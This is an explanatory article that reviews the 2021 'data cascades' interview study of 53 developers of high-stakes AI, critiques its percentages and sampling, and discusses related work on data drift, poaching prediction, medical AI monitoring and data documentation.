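# The "data cascades" study: neglected data work in high-stakes AI

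## What did the study ask, and what can its headline numbers show?

In mid-2020, six Google researchers interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for purposes such as detecting cancer, spotting crop disease, assessing loans and protecting wildlife. Their paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), reported that small problems with data often went unnoticed early in a project and grew until the system failed in use. The researchers called this pattern a data cascade. They reported that 49 of the 53 people had experienced at least one, and they judged most cascades avoidable.

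AI systems of this kind mostly learn from examples. A team gathers images, records or sensor readings, people label them (this scan shows a tumour, that one does not), and a training program adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. The labour divides roughly into data work, which means defining, collecting, labelling, cleaning, documenting and maintaining the data that a system learns from or runs on, and model work, which means designing, training and tuning the model. Sambasivan (2021), in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a summary for Google's research blog, mentions that data work involves data collectors, annotators and developers, and often database, legal and licensing teams. The remark in the paper's title came from an interviewee who worked on healthcare AI in India.

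The study concerns high-stakes AI, meaning AI used where errors can harm the safety or well-being of living beings. This includes humanitarian projects and ordinary commercial uses such as credit assessment, where an error can deny someone a loan. Sambasivan and colleagues chose to study high-stakes AI for several reasons. Developers were moving into fields like maternal health and road safety, where bad data can hurt people who are already vulnerable. Ready-made datasets are scarce in such fields because nobody routinely records things like how far villagers walk to fetch water, the way a website logs clicks. The work also requires knowledge from different professions, since an engineer may not know what a fractured bone looks like on an X-ray. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute two well-known disappointments to poor data practices: IBM's cancer-treatment AI, which lost accuracy, and Google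 Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from web searches and missed the peak by 140%.

The study defines data cascades as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", which build up technical debt over time. "Downstream" refers to the later stages of a project, such as deployment, and "upstream" to the earlier ones, such as data collection. Technical debt is a software engineering term for the extra work that accumulates when programmers take shortcuts. The idea dates from 1992, when the programmer Ward Cunningham compared such shortcuts to borrowing money. The team saves time at first, but every new feature then takes extra effort, like interest on a loan.

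In one of the study's examples, developers used clean images to train models to detect eye disease, because clean images produce high scores. Once the models were in use, small specks of dust on the images were enough to make them miss the disease. The training set was unlike the images the models would later have to read, and the high scores did not reveal this mismatch. One interviewee, who worked on healthcare in a West African country, said that a patient whom such a model wrongly clears may go blind. The developers also then have to do the data work they skipped at the start, on a system already in use. A data fault becomes a cascade only when it goes uncaught for some time and later decisions rest on it, so a mislabelled image that someone catches the next morning does not qualify.

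### The authors and the interviews

All six authors (Nithya Sambasivan, Shivani Kapania, Hannah Highfill, Diana Akrong, Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo) worked for Google Research, and the paper gives their address as Mountain View, California. The study's link to India is Sambasivan. According to Google's *What drives Nithya Sambasivan’s fight for fairness*, she founded the human-computer interaction group (which studies how people use technology and how to design it around them) at the company's India research lab. Yagnik (2019), in *Google Research India*, announced the lab in September 2019 as a Bangalore centre for basic research in computer science and AI, and for applying that research in fields such as healthcare, agriculture and education. Kapania joined Google Research in Bangalore in May 2020, the month the interviews began. The paper won a Best Paper Award, given to the top 1%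 of submissions, at CHI 2021, a conference on human-computer interaction.

The researchers wanted to know how practitioners think about and handle data, from collection to the AI system's live use. They held semi-structured interviews by video between May and July 2020, working from a set list of topics but free to follow up on whatever the practitioners raised. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes. The topics included data sources, what data quality means, how early decisions affect later stages, accountability, incentives and useful remedies.

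| | The 53 participants |
|---|---|
| Where they or their projects were based | India 23, United States 16, Nigeria 10, Kenya 2, Uganda 1, Ghana 1 |
| Workplace | Startups 28, large companies 16, academia 9 |
| Role | AI engineers 17, startup founders 17, professors 6, data scientists 6, research scientists 6, programme manager 1 |
| Gender | Men 45, women 8 |

On average, these people had one or more degrees in an AI-related field and over four or five years of experience. All of them came from the AI side of a project. The nurses, farmers and wildlife patrollers who collect much of the data appear only in what developers and founders said about them, which is a real gap in a study about the neglect of data work. The authors attribute the gender imbalance among participants to the AI industry's own imbalance and to the limits of their sampling.

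Health and wellness was the largest field, with 19 people, followed by food and agriculture with 10. Percentages based on these counts would be unreliable, because the published counts by field add up to 54, one more than the number of participants, and the entry for education lists the same examples (loans and insurance claims) as the entry for finance. Participant 4 also appears under healthcare in some places and road safety in another, which may be because many interviewees had worked in more than one field.

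The team recruited participants through developer communities, mailing lists, professional networks and personal contacts. They used purposive sampling (choosing people for their relevant experience) and snowball sampling (finding new participants through existing ones). They continued until saturation, when further interviews stop adding new themes. Participants received gift cards worth US$100 in the United States, US$27 in India and US$35 in the African countries, except for government employees, whose workplace rules did not allow it.

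Two members of the team then independently read all the material several times and drew up categories with descriptions and examples. They started from eight broad headings based on the study's aims, such as how data problems enter a project and what incentives people face. The group discussed and refined the categories and added narrower ones, such as "domain expertise: misaligned goals". The final scheme had three top-level categories (the characteristics of cascades, the factors behind them, and their types) containing 18 subcategories. To calculate the percentages, the researchers coded each transcript for the interviewee's own experiences of cascades.

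### What the percentages count

The headline figure is that 49 of the study's 53 participants (92%) reported at least one data cascade. Two or more were reported by 24 participants (45.3%), so 25 reported exactly one and four reported none.

These figures count people, not projects, and the share of projects that had a cascade cannot be calculated from them. The paper does not report how many projects the 53 participants had worked on between them, and some seem to have shared one, since two tell the same story about collecting data in a Nordic ocean. Suppose that each person has worked on five projects, and that each project independently has a 40% chance of a cascade. The expected share of people who have met at least one cascade is then 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, even though most projects go well. The 40% rate and the five projects are only illustrative, and nothing in the paper suggests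 that either is correct.

The 45.3% figure is also ambiguous. Sambasivan and colleagues describe it in their introduction as the share who reported two or more cascades "in a given project", but in their findings as the share who experienced two or more "each", which could mean over a career. Two cascades in one project would be stronger evidence that data problems cluster or feed one another than two over a career.

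The abstract reports "92% prevalence", and prevalence normally means the share of a defined population that has a condition. If the 53 interviewees had been a random sample of everyone who builds high-stakes AI, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to 97% for that figure and from about 33% to 59% for the other headline figure. Even these wide ranges overstate the study's precision, because the interviewees were recruited through purposive and snowball sampling. Those methods are sensible for finding people with relevant experience but poor for measuring how common that experience is. People with troubled projects may be more likely to accept an interview about data problems, or to know others like themselves.

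The researchers were right to mention saturation. If the last several interviews produced no new themes, that is some reason to think they had found the main kinds of cascade, but it doesn't show how often each kind occurs.

The researchers developed their definition of a data cascade from these same interviews, then counted how many of the interviews contained one. Qualitative researchers usually develop concepts from their material, but a definition developed from 53 accounts will tend to fit most of them. A fair test of how widespread cascades are would apply the finished definition to a new group of people.

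The accounts are also self-reports. The researchers did not watch participants work or examine their datasets. When a developer says that a model failed because of its data, the developer may be right, but the model may instead have been at fault, or the problem may have been one that no model could solve. The authors explain that the pandemic prevented travel, so they could not shadow participants or interview them on site. They add that they approached each theme through several questions and asked for examples. This helps somewhat, because an interviewee who has to describe a particular camera or hospital has less room for vague complaint, but the explanation for each failure still depends on one person's account.

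Self-report can also undercount cascades. According to the paper, the worst cascades were completely unknown to the practitioners, and some took two or three years to surface. A practitioner with an undiscovered cascade would have honestly reported none. The four people who reported no cascade may have avoided one through care or luck, or theirs may not have surfaced yet.

The authors did not calculate inter-rater reliability, a measure of how often two people working separately assign the same code to the same passage. They defend this with a phrase from the literature on qualitative methods, that codes are "our process, not product". On this view, coding helps researchers arrive at themes, and readers should judge the themes. That seems right for most of the paper, but it is much less convincing for the percentages, which are calculated directly from the codes. If a second reader had struck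 out five of the 49 cases, 92% would have become 83%. Five changes either way would put the 45.3% anywhere from 36% to 55%. Without the check, we do not know whether a second reader would have made any changes.

Finally, the study has no comparison group. The authors argue that cascades arise when developers apply conventional AI habits to high-stakes fields, where data are scarce and conditions are messy. This may well be true, but they did not interview people who build systems such as advertising or film recommendations, so the figures cannot show that high-stakes projects suffer more from cascades. They limit their analysis to high-stakes projects and say only that they "believe" similar problems may exist, in milder or stronger forms, throughout AI.

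Despite these limits, the interviews give good evidence that data cascades happen in many settings, including to experienced and well-meaning developers. Even if a third of the 49 people interviewed were wrong about why their projects went badly, more than 30 would remain, working on different problems for different employers on three continents. It would be hard to attribute their accounts to one careless team or one bad dataset. However, the interviews do not provide a failure rate for high-stakes AI.

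In her blog post for Google, Sambasivan describes the work as the first she and her colleagues know of to "formalize, measure, and discuss" data cascades in real-world projects. "Formalize" and "discuss" are fair, but "measure" is stronger than the study's design warrants. The study counted the people who recalled a cascade when a researcher asked about their data. Sambasivan also writes in the post that cascades often have no clear indicators, tools or metrics for detecting them or measuring their effects, and the study did not supply any.

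## How does a small data problem grow into a failed AI system?

Most of the cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues describe began while a team was deciding what data to collect or collecting it, and the team noticed them only when it evaluated or deployed the finished model. A team that starts with unusually clean images, like the developers in the eye-disease example, labels them, picks a model that suits them, tunes it and shows the results to a funder. At each step, the team assumes that later images will be just as clean.

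In the study, the damage ranged from wasted time to harm to the people the systems were meant to help. Some teams threw away whole datasets, damaged their relationships with partners or abandoned their projects. Attempts to fix the problems sometimes caused further cascades.

### Why ordinary test scores miss the problem

The developers had no measure of data quality, so they relied on scores for the whole system, such as accuracy (the share of answers that are right). Developers usually set aside part of a dataset, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. This method catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it doesn't detect a flaw that runs through the whole dataset, because both parts contain it.

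BEACON, an intensive-care model that predicts organ failure, had a blind spot of this sort. *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which presents a system for recording what medical AI does in live use, includes an analysis of BEACON's predictions. It reports that the average risk score for patients close to circulatory failure fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their latest lactate test (a blood test that helps to reveal such failure) grew older. A doctor could take the falling score as good news when nobody had tested the patient lately. Earlier researchers had looked for this effect and found only a minor one, but they had excluded moments with missing measurements from both training and testing, and the problem arises at those moments.

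A model's scores can also stay level while the live data change. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took before and after COVID-19 arrived. The researchers' model's overall score barely moved during the first wave, although the disease had obviously changed what the X-rays showed. A statistical test that compared new images and model outputs with older ones did detect the change, after a delay. Such tests need a lot of data. When the researchers simulated a rise in the share of male patients, the test never detected it in samples of 500 images. It did in samples of 4,000 once the rise reached 40%, but a small hospital may need months to take that many chest X-rays.

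A steady score may mean that the change did no harm. But the score is an average, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that averages can hide poor performance in patient subgroups. If accuracy drops from 90% to 50% for one patient in twenty, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

Sambasivan and colleagues report that the teams with the fewest cascades sought feedback at every step, ran their models often, worked closely with domain experts and field partners, documented their data clearly and monitored new data. The researchers give no counts for these habits, and careful teams may also have had more money and time. The researchers add that avoiding cascades depends on such resources, access to experts and stable regulation.

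They sort the cascades into four kinds, and one person could report several.

### Contact with a messy physical world

The most common kind of cascade, reported by 29 of the 53 participants, arose when live data stopped resembling the training data. About three quarters of the participants used cameras, sensors or other hardware to capture data. Teams often collected their training data under controlled conditions, whereas one developer described live conditions as "utter chaos". In the study, "drift" means a change that makes live data differ from training data, whether that change is in the hardware, the environment or human behaviour.

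Even tiny hardware drift can cause problems. On a road-safety project in India, a camera that the weather had moved even slightly could no longer be used to detect traffic violations. A healthcare developer said that a drop of oil or water can blur an image enough for a model to classify it as cancer. Another team dug into the ground and cut into pipes to install water-use sensors, then found it very hard to tell when the buried sensors had drifted.

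In a case of environmental drift, a US landslide model that compared images from before and after a suspected slide misclassified new houses, new roads and growing vegetation as landslides. Human drift can be harder to foresee. One developer said that a COVID-19 model needed entirely different assumptions on day 100 of the pandemic than on day 1. Another recalled an acquaintance's medication-tracking system for older adults, which stopped receiving data from one user because the user had died. The developer worried that in mental health, too, missing data might mean that someone was getting worse, although a model could easily treat it as only missing data.

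The cascades that took two or three years to surface were of this kind, and they almost always surfaced in live use. The delay makes sense because a newly installed camera has not had time to move. Some models then failed completely, and some teams abandoned their projects. A few practitioners had guarded against this by constantly checking incoming data, often example by example, and retraining the model when something changed. Others added noisy images to the training set or taught the people operating the system how it used their data.

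Checking the inputs can shorten the delay considerably. *A global log for medical AI* describes a model that the Israeli health organisation Clalit uses to estimate patients' risk of going into hospital. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new kit for measuring an enzyme in the blood, one of the model's 48 inputs. Clalit was monitoring those inputs and had detected the resulting shift by mid-2023. But the harm avoided was small. Without a correction, about 1% of patients would have had a risk estimate more than one percentage point off after 18 months. A shift in an input with more weight could have done more damage.

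Eye screening is more comparable to what the interviewees described. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial programs in northern India on photographs of the same 500 eyes. A specialist found diabetic eye disease in 133 eyes, and one of the programs reported it in 446. The researchers then installed the best of the three at a health centre in Punjab. Human graders there judged the photographs of 50 of 686 eyes too poor to use, but the program rejected only four. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens.

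Duggal and colleagues also report that the program and the graders agreed more about image quality over the weeks, which they attribute to the camera operator's growing skill. That finding is doubtful. They give an overall agreement of 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but the figure calculated from their own counts is about 0.14.

A program can also refer patients to a specialist when it cannot grade their images. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one such program, which had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter, specialists graded a random sample of the images. The program rejected 20.9% of the sampled images as ungradable, against 13.1% for the specialists, so some patients make an unnecessary trip. But all 146 sampled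 patients with severe disease received a referral. Google developed the program and employs many of the researchers. The study left out images on which the three graders could not agree. Those were probably the harder ones, so the result may make the program look somewhat better than it is.

Breast screening has the same problem with equipment. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that machines differ in their settings and software versions, so live images may not match those developers used to train their AI.

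### Too little domain expertise

Twenty-three participants reported cascades that began when developers made decisions about a subject they did not know well. The developers discarded records, corrected values, merged datasets and decided what counted as a right answer. Many teams worked with domain experts, but mostly to collect data or find out why a model was failing.

In India, a wildlife team deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike, and patrollers told the team the predicted locations were wrong. The team did not learn that most poaching attacks were missing from the data until it worked with the patrollers. Patrollers were already stretched, and following the model could have concentrated them in a few places and left others open to poachers.

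Unrecorded attacks are a persistent problem in poaching prediction. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), who worked with rangers in Uganda and Cambodia, explain that a recorded snare proves a poacher was there, while an empty record is much weaker evidence that none was. Poachers hide snares well, and rangers walk only a few paths through each square kilometre. In Cambodia they patrol by motorbike, which makes snares even easier to miss. Up to 99.6% of the records in such datasets are empty. Xu and colleagues therefore trained parts of their model without the empty records from lightly patrolled squares, but kept every record of poaching.

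*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang et al., 2025) addresses the same problem by estimating poaching and detection separately. Let r be the chance that poachers were active in a square that month, and p the chance that one patrol finds the evidence if they were. The chance that n patrols find nothing is then (1 − r) + r(1 − p)ⁿ. If r is 50% and p is 30%, the chance that two patrols find nothing is 74.5%. An ordinary dataset would label all such cases "no poaching", even though poachers were active in about a third of them (24.5 out of 74.5).

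This method predicted poaching somewhat better on average than the alternatives when tested on past records from two Ugandan parks. But nobody knows how many attacks the rangers missed, so the researchers could only score their predictions against what rangers had found. Expertise can keep a team from assuming that an area with no recorded poaching had none, but it can't recover the attacks that went unrecorded.

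Ground truth, meaning the labels a team treats as correct, caused trouble in insurance too. A developer in India estimated that 10–15% of the past decisions used to train a claims model were wrong, and said there was no way to go back and correct them. If the estimate is right, a model that decided every claim correctly would score only 85–90% on those records, while one that repeated every past decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%. But this is one person's estimate, and some of the "errors" may be differences of judgement, since the developer also said that two people may disagree about whether to accept a claim.

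In other cases, the data left people out. The developer of a writing tool for students had not considered how it would affect students from poor families or those who wrote English in a different style. Another developer asked whether a team could take 90% of its data from one hospital and expect the model to work everywhere.

Teams usually discovered these faults through complaints from clients, poor performance or a manual review of the data with partners. They then had to relabel data, find new sources or go back into the field. Some data, such as those from underwater exploration, were so expensive that a team could collect them only once. A few teams had asked experts at the start what a representative dataset would look like, for instance how defects in farm produce differ by variety and region.

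### Conflicting rewards

Seventeen participants described cascades in which the people collecting the data had little reason to do it the way the developers needed. Budgets were small, so teams often added data collection to the existing duties of nurses, farmers and patrollers without paying them properly for the extra work. The heads of partner organisations might gain joint publications or media attention, but the frontline workers did not. A startup founder in India quoted a community health worker, earning 3,000 rupees a month, who had collected good data but lost the motivation to continue when their pay didn't rise.

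On another healthcare project in India, 25–30% of doctors' recordings lasted less than ten minutes, too short for any analysis, because the doctors did not want to run the test for longer. The team had to explain why the length mattered. The doctors had a point, since collecting data takes time away from patients. One developer said that when clinicians type while a patient waits, "that has a human cost".

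In a wildlife project in the United States, field staff often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded their position once an hour instead of every five minutes. The developer called the resulting data useless. Sambasivan and colleagues place this case under conflicting rewards, but it is not obvious that rewards caused the staff to forget, and a reminder in the app might have fixed the problem. The four kinds of cascade are useful headings, but where a case belongs depends on the researchers' judgement about its cause.

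These problems often surfaced well into deployment, when relations with the partners could already be beyond repair. Some teams switched to another data source or quit. Paying more did not reliably help. Some field workers made up data when they received no extra pay or were paid per task, and high payments sometimes led collectors to gather too many examples of one type. One healthcare developer in India improved data quality by immediately showing field partners how good their data was.

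In *Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare*, Karunasena, Ambiya and colleagues (2020) tried to measure directly how carefully health workers collect data. The team, from Google Research India, Singapore Management University and the Indian charity Khushi Baby, studied records from 74 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan, each responsible for about 200 mothers and infants. The state's database contained fewer than half of the expected maternal and child deaths. It also contained many normal urine test results, although nurse-midwives often did not ask for a sample because the health camp had no private bathroom.

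The charity supplied 11 warning signs, such as a high share of blood pressure readings of exactly 120/80 or 110/70. For each sign, the researchers compared a worker's monthly percentage with those of all workers in all recorded months, which gave a number between 0 and 1. They squared the 11 numbers, added them and took the square root, so that a higher score meant less careful work. They could not simply search for unusual records, because they suspected that most of the data were poor and the unusual records might therefore come from careful workers.

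Observers from the charity then watched workers on site, and their judgement matched the score in 67% of cases. The authors report 84%, because they add another 17% in which they believe the score caught something the observers missed. The 67% is the safer figure, because the authors sided with their own tool in the added cases. Even a perfectly accurate score would show only where the data were poor. The authors list overwork, low pay and missing equipment among the causes, which ranking the workers does not address.

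### Poor documentation across organisations

Eleven participants reported cascades that began when data passed between people or organisations without an adequate description. Missing details included how, when and where the data was collected, with what equipment and in what weather. A medical robotics team in the United States lost four months of data when details about it were missing and collaborators changed its layout without understanding what it was for.

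A clean-energy developer in the United States made assumptions about the timestamps in a power plant's records, but the plant's times did not match those in the satellite data. A developer working on criminal justice in India knew that the season affected the data, but often had no dates and had to reject records that might have been relevant. Place names could also be unclear, since "Lagos" may mean the city or the state. Teams mostly found such problems by chance, while looking through records by hand.

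Two participants who worked on fish farming avoided this problem. They had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean, so they wrote a plan in advance and took detailed notes. When a fault later appeared in the data, a note of when the team had stopped for lunch helped them diagnose it and save a large part of the dataset. Xu and colleagues lacked this kind of detail for their ranger patrols. They wanted to use the time spent in each square as a measure of how hard the rangers had looked. But the rangers typically logged their position only every 30 minutes and did not mark lunch breaks or overnight camps, so the researchers had to use distance alone.

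An undocumented dataset can also spread beyond the project that created it. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, by Gibson, White and colleagues, examines two health datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where anyone can share data. Gibson could find no information about where the data came from. The team found 124 published papers that used the datasets, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026). QUT (2026), the Australian university behind the study, reports that the datasets met none of nine criteria for documenting the origin of data, and that journals have retracted seven of the papers. Missing documentation doesn't prove that the data are false, but it means a doctor cannot know whether they describe real patients.

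### How the regions compare

Sambasivan and colleagues publish the regional results as percentages. The table gives the numbers of people behind them.

| Kind of cascade | India (of 23) | African countries (of 14) | United States (of 16) | All (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy physical world | 13 | 6 | 10 | 29 (54.7%) |
| Too little domain expertise | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 (43.4%) |
| Conflicting rewards | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 (32.1%) |
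| Poor documentation | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 (20.8%) |

The widest gap is in conflicting rewards, which 8 of 14 participants in the African countries reported (57.1%), against 2 of 16 in the United States (12.5%). These groups are so small that if the researchers had classified two people in each group differently, the counts would be 6 and 4.

Such a gap could be due to chance. If the participants had been random samples, which they were not, from groups that did not really differ, a gap at least this wide would appear about 2% of the time. But the table has twelve possible comparisons between pairs of regions, and the chance that at least one would show a gap this unlikely could be as high as one in five.

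The difference between countries may still be real, but for a reason that has little to do with geography itself. Participants in the United States mostly used existing sources such as satellite images and public datasets, while most of those in India and the African countries collected data from scratch with field partners. Developers who download satellite images don't rely on underpaid nurses to collect their data. Yet only 7 of the 23 participants in India reported conflicting rewards, so working with field partners cannot be the whole explanation. A better test would compare projects within the same country that do and don't collect their own data.

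## Why was data work neglected, and what did the authors propose?

About 39 of the study's 53 participants (74%) had collected data from scratch, usually through field partners, meaning organisations or workers outside the AI team. Many admitted they were unprepared for this, and some gave up on their projects as a result. Yet these developers knew that data quality mattered, and Sambasivan and colleagues describe them as deeply committed to the vulnerable people their systems affected. The researchers therefore trace the neglect mainly to how the AI field rewards, funds and trains developers.

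New models led to publications and citations, which helped people get jobs and research posts. Careful data work was hard to track and earned little credit. A developer who raises a model's accuracy from 85% to 90% can show an employer the improvement, but one who spends a month correcting labels may only have prevented a failure that nobody will hear about. The remark in the paper's title was about this imbalance. The delay before failures appear probably makes it worse, since a developer who neglects the data may have moved on by then.

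More than half of the participants worked at startups, so academic prestige can't fully explain the neglect of data work. Startups had tight deadlines and thin margins. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data collection and labelling, especially in India and the African countries, where the market was young and buyers were sensitive to price. Clients still expected "magic", meaning high performance, and had little interest in how developers achieved it. Some developers responded by inflating their models' scores for client demonstrations. Developers generally improved performance by adjusting hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as how quickly the model learns) rather than by improving the data.

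The participants' education had not prepared them for data work. AI courses used small, clean practice datasets, such as census records that anyone can download. They rarely covered how to design data collection, train the people who label examples, document a dataset or handle live data. A healthcare developer in a West African country said, "In real life, we never see clean data." Most of the US participants had specialised in AI in graduate school, while most of those in India and the African countries had taught themselves after a computer science degree, but neither route put much emphasis on data.

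Sambasivan and colleagues also see some hostility in AI towards domain experts. They cite a quip attributed to Frederick Jelinek, a speech recognition researcher, that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. The quip made some sense when developers could make easy progress by adding more data, but it makes less for a rare disease, where there may be few examples and only a specialist can label them.

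Developers in all the countries had similar access to models, since anyone could download open-source code and pre-trained models. Access to data and computing power was much less equal. Using data from elsewhere didn't always help. One clean-energy developer in the United States trained a model on satellite data from the country's north-east but could not apply it to the intended location, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different.

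This explanation for the neglect is plausible, and a second study supports it. For *When is Machine Learning Data Good?*, Thakkar, Ismail and colleagues (2022) interviewed 46 people who work with public health data in India, including ten AI developers. These developers had also trained on high-quality datasets and received no direct reward for routine data work. One said that students preferred "cooler things like the algorithm". Others felt pressure to choose technically deep problems over easier ones that might do more good. The two studies are only partly independent, because Sambasivan worked on both and the interviews took place at around the same time.

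But these pressures affect nearly everyone in the field, so they cannot explain why some participants reported several cascades and others none. To find out how much rewards matter, researchers would need to compare teams that reward data work with similar teams that don't.

### Goodness of fit and goodness of data

Developers also lacked a way to see what they were neglecting. They measured goodness of fit, which is how well a model's outputs match a given dataset. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that developers also needed to measure goodness of data, which is how faithfully and completely the dataset represents what it is meant to describe.

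For example, a park might contain 100 poaching sites, of which patrols have recorded only the 40 near roads. If a model finds all 40 and none of the others, its recall (the share of real cases it finds) is 100% on the records but 40% in the park. The developers would see only the 100% figure, even if they tested the model on records they had held back, because those also come from near the roads.

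Now suppose a second model finds 30 of the recorded sites and 35 of the unrecorded ones. It is clearly more useful, because it finds 65 of the 100 sites. But its recall on the records is only 75%, and the developers would count its 35 correct predictions away from the roads as false alarms. If they choose between the models by score, they will pick the worse one, so goodness of fit can mislead them about which model is better as well as about how good a model is.

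Sambasivan and colleagues divide goodness of data into fidelity and validity. Fidelity is how accurately and comprehensively the data represent the phenomenon. In the example, the records cover 40% of the sites and are heavily skewed towards roads. Validity is how well the data explain things related to the phenomenon. Wildlife developers in the study had not recorded where the water sources were, which areas were farmland, or whether a person in the data was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher, and they realised late that they needed this information.

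Calculating the 40% figure requires knowing that there are 100 sites, and a real team would know only about the 40. It could send patrols to randomly chosen places to estimate how many sites the records miss, but this costs money and the patrols would miss some sites too. Measuring goodness of data usually requires a second, better source of information about the world, which teams in these fields tend to lack.

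It is also unclear how far anyone could standardise such measures. Sambasivan and colleagues call for standard metrics but observe that "representative" means something different for every problem. Coverage of roads and forests matters for poaching, while coverage of hospitals and age groups may matter for cancer. A checklist that each field adapts seems more realistic than a single score. Practitioners do not yet seem to have either. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites interviews by Qian and colleagues with ten dataset practitioners at one organisation, who considered quality a priority but had no shared definition of it and often checked it by ad hoc inspection.

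### The proposals

The authors put better measures first because these would let a team find gaps while it is still collecting data, and because it is hard to reward what nobody can measure.

The authors want AI conferences to bring research on data into the mainstream and to require papers to disclose how their datasets were made and what ethical issues they raise. They also want employers to count data collection, documentation, maintenance and repair towards promotion, as they do good software engineering. This would address the imbalance that the interviewees complained about, but the result would depend on what employers reward. Some field workers in the study made up data when they were paid per task, and a company that promoted people for the number of images they labelled could have the same problem.

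In education, the authors propose training in data collection, ethics and working with other professions. Much of the material already exists in human-computer interaction, where researchers have long studied how to collect information from people. The authors also want developers to get feedback at every stage of a project, instead of waiting for complaints after launch. Teams could borrow some practices from software engineering, such as shared style guides, peer review and clearly assigned roles. Better tools would also help. Existing ones are mostly for inspecting and cleaning datasets, and are less useful for deciding what data to collect or monitoring what arrives after launch.

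The authors also recommend lasting partnerships with domain experts and field partners, who would help define the problem, decide how often to collect data and check the model's outputs. Partners would share the credit, for example through joint publications. Joint publications may suit a radiologist better than a farmer, who might prefer to be paid. Partnership doesn't guarantee fair treatment. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024) cites Birhane and colleagues' argument that taking part in AI development can be extractive to varying degrees, particularly when performance is the main goal.

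For poorer countries, the authors propose open datasets with personal details removed, and tools and training for collecting more data. In her blog post, Sambasivan also proposes data policies and AI education for policymakers and civil society. Open datasets would spare some teams from starting with nothing. But as the satellite example suggests, a dataset may not be much use in a place with different conditions, so many teams would still have to collect some of their own data.

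### Data excellence

The authors use the term "data excellence" for treating careful data work as a valued and rewarded part of building AI. Two of them, Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh, developed the idea further with colleagues outside the study. *Data Excellence for AI* (Aroyo, Lease and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2020 workshop that drew more than 100 participants from 60 institutions. The organisers proposed that excellent data accurately represent a phenomenon and are collected, stored and used responsibly. Such data should also be maintainable over time, reusable for other purposes and able to explain or predict something.

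Aroyo and colleagues base their case on the history of software. After decades of catastrophic failures, software engineers adopted code reviews, shared standards, debugging tools and incentives to put quality ahead of speed. Data work had no comparable framework, and the article names four properties that one should cover. Fidelity and validity mean roughly what they do in the interview study. Maintainability concerns keeping a large dataset in good order. Reliability means that the data are consistent and that others could reproduce them. For example, if two groups of doctors label the same scans and disagree on a third of them, a model's high score against one group's labels is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

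The comparison with software helps up to a point. Andrea Olgiati, a speaker at the workshop, suggested automatic tests for datasets, like the small tests that programmers write for code. They would check that labels have the right format and the right meaning. Format is easier to check, because a program can immediately reject a blood pressure reading that contains letters. But it can't detect whether a tired nurse made up a plausible reading of 120/80. Checking that requires another measurement or someone who was there.

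Another speaker, Peter Hallinan, defined data excellence as the best trade-off between quality, cost and speed within fixed constraints such as privacy. By this definition, a dataset with known flaws could be excellent if fixing them would cost too much. The definition is more realistic than demanding perfect data, but a company under pressure could use it to excuse the neglect that the interview study describes. Workshop participants did not resolve how much documentation is enough when a deadline is close.

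### Could teams have avoided their cascades?

The interview study calls data cascades "often avoidable" in its abstract and "largely avoidable" in its introduction. The evidence is that the least affected teams reported good habits, such as regular feedback. Nobody tested these habits by assigning them to some teams and not others, so better funding could account for the difference. A project that is going well may also find it easier to keep its partners.

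The comparison is also flawed because teams that check their data often will have fewer cascades almost by definition. A data fault becomes a cascade only if it goes uncaught for some time. Catching a fault early does reduce the damage, but the comparison doesn't show how much checking a team needs or whether the benefit is worth the effort.

A trial could answer some of these questions. A health project could give a randomly chosen half of its clinics immediate feedback on their data quality, then compare the errors in the two groups' data and the performance of models trained on each group's data. Such feedback is a good candidate for a trial because one developer in the study said it had improved data quality.

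The authors note that teams also need money, time, stable regulation and access to experts, which is a large caveat for a startup whose clients won't pay for data. They report that early action was rare, partly because data were scarce and teams depended on partners. Sambasivan's blog post reports that early interventions can prevent cascades but leaves out these conditions.

Some cascades were clearly more avoidable than others. Writing down when a team stopped for lunch takes almost no effort. Nobody building a COVID-19 model on the first day of the pandemic could have collected data on how people would behave on day 100, although regular checks might have shown when the model was out of date. The claim that cascades are "often avoidable" is a reasonable guess about what a well-funded team could achieve, but a less convincing description of what the interviewees could have done with the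 resources they had.

### Who gets the blame for bad data

Developers often receive poor data from people they have never met. In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. They found that developers treated domain experts, such as farmers and radiologists, as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardised tasks. When the data were poor, developers blamed the experts, calling them corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and some tried to improve the data by disciplining the experts. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan argue that this deskills the experts, because projects use their labour but not their judgement. They want experts to help create both datasets and models.

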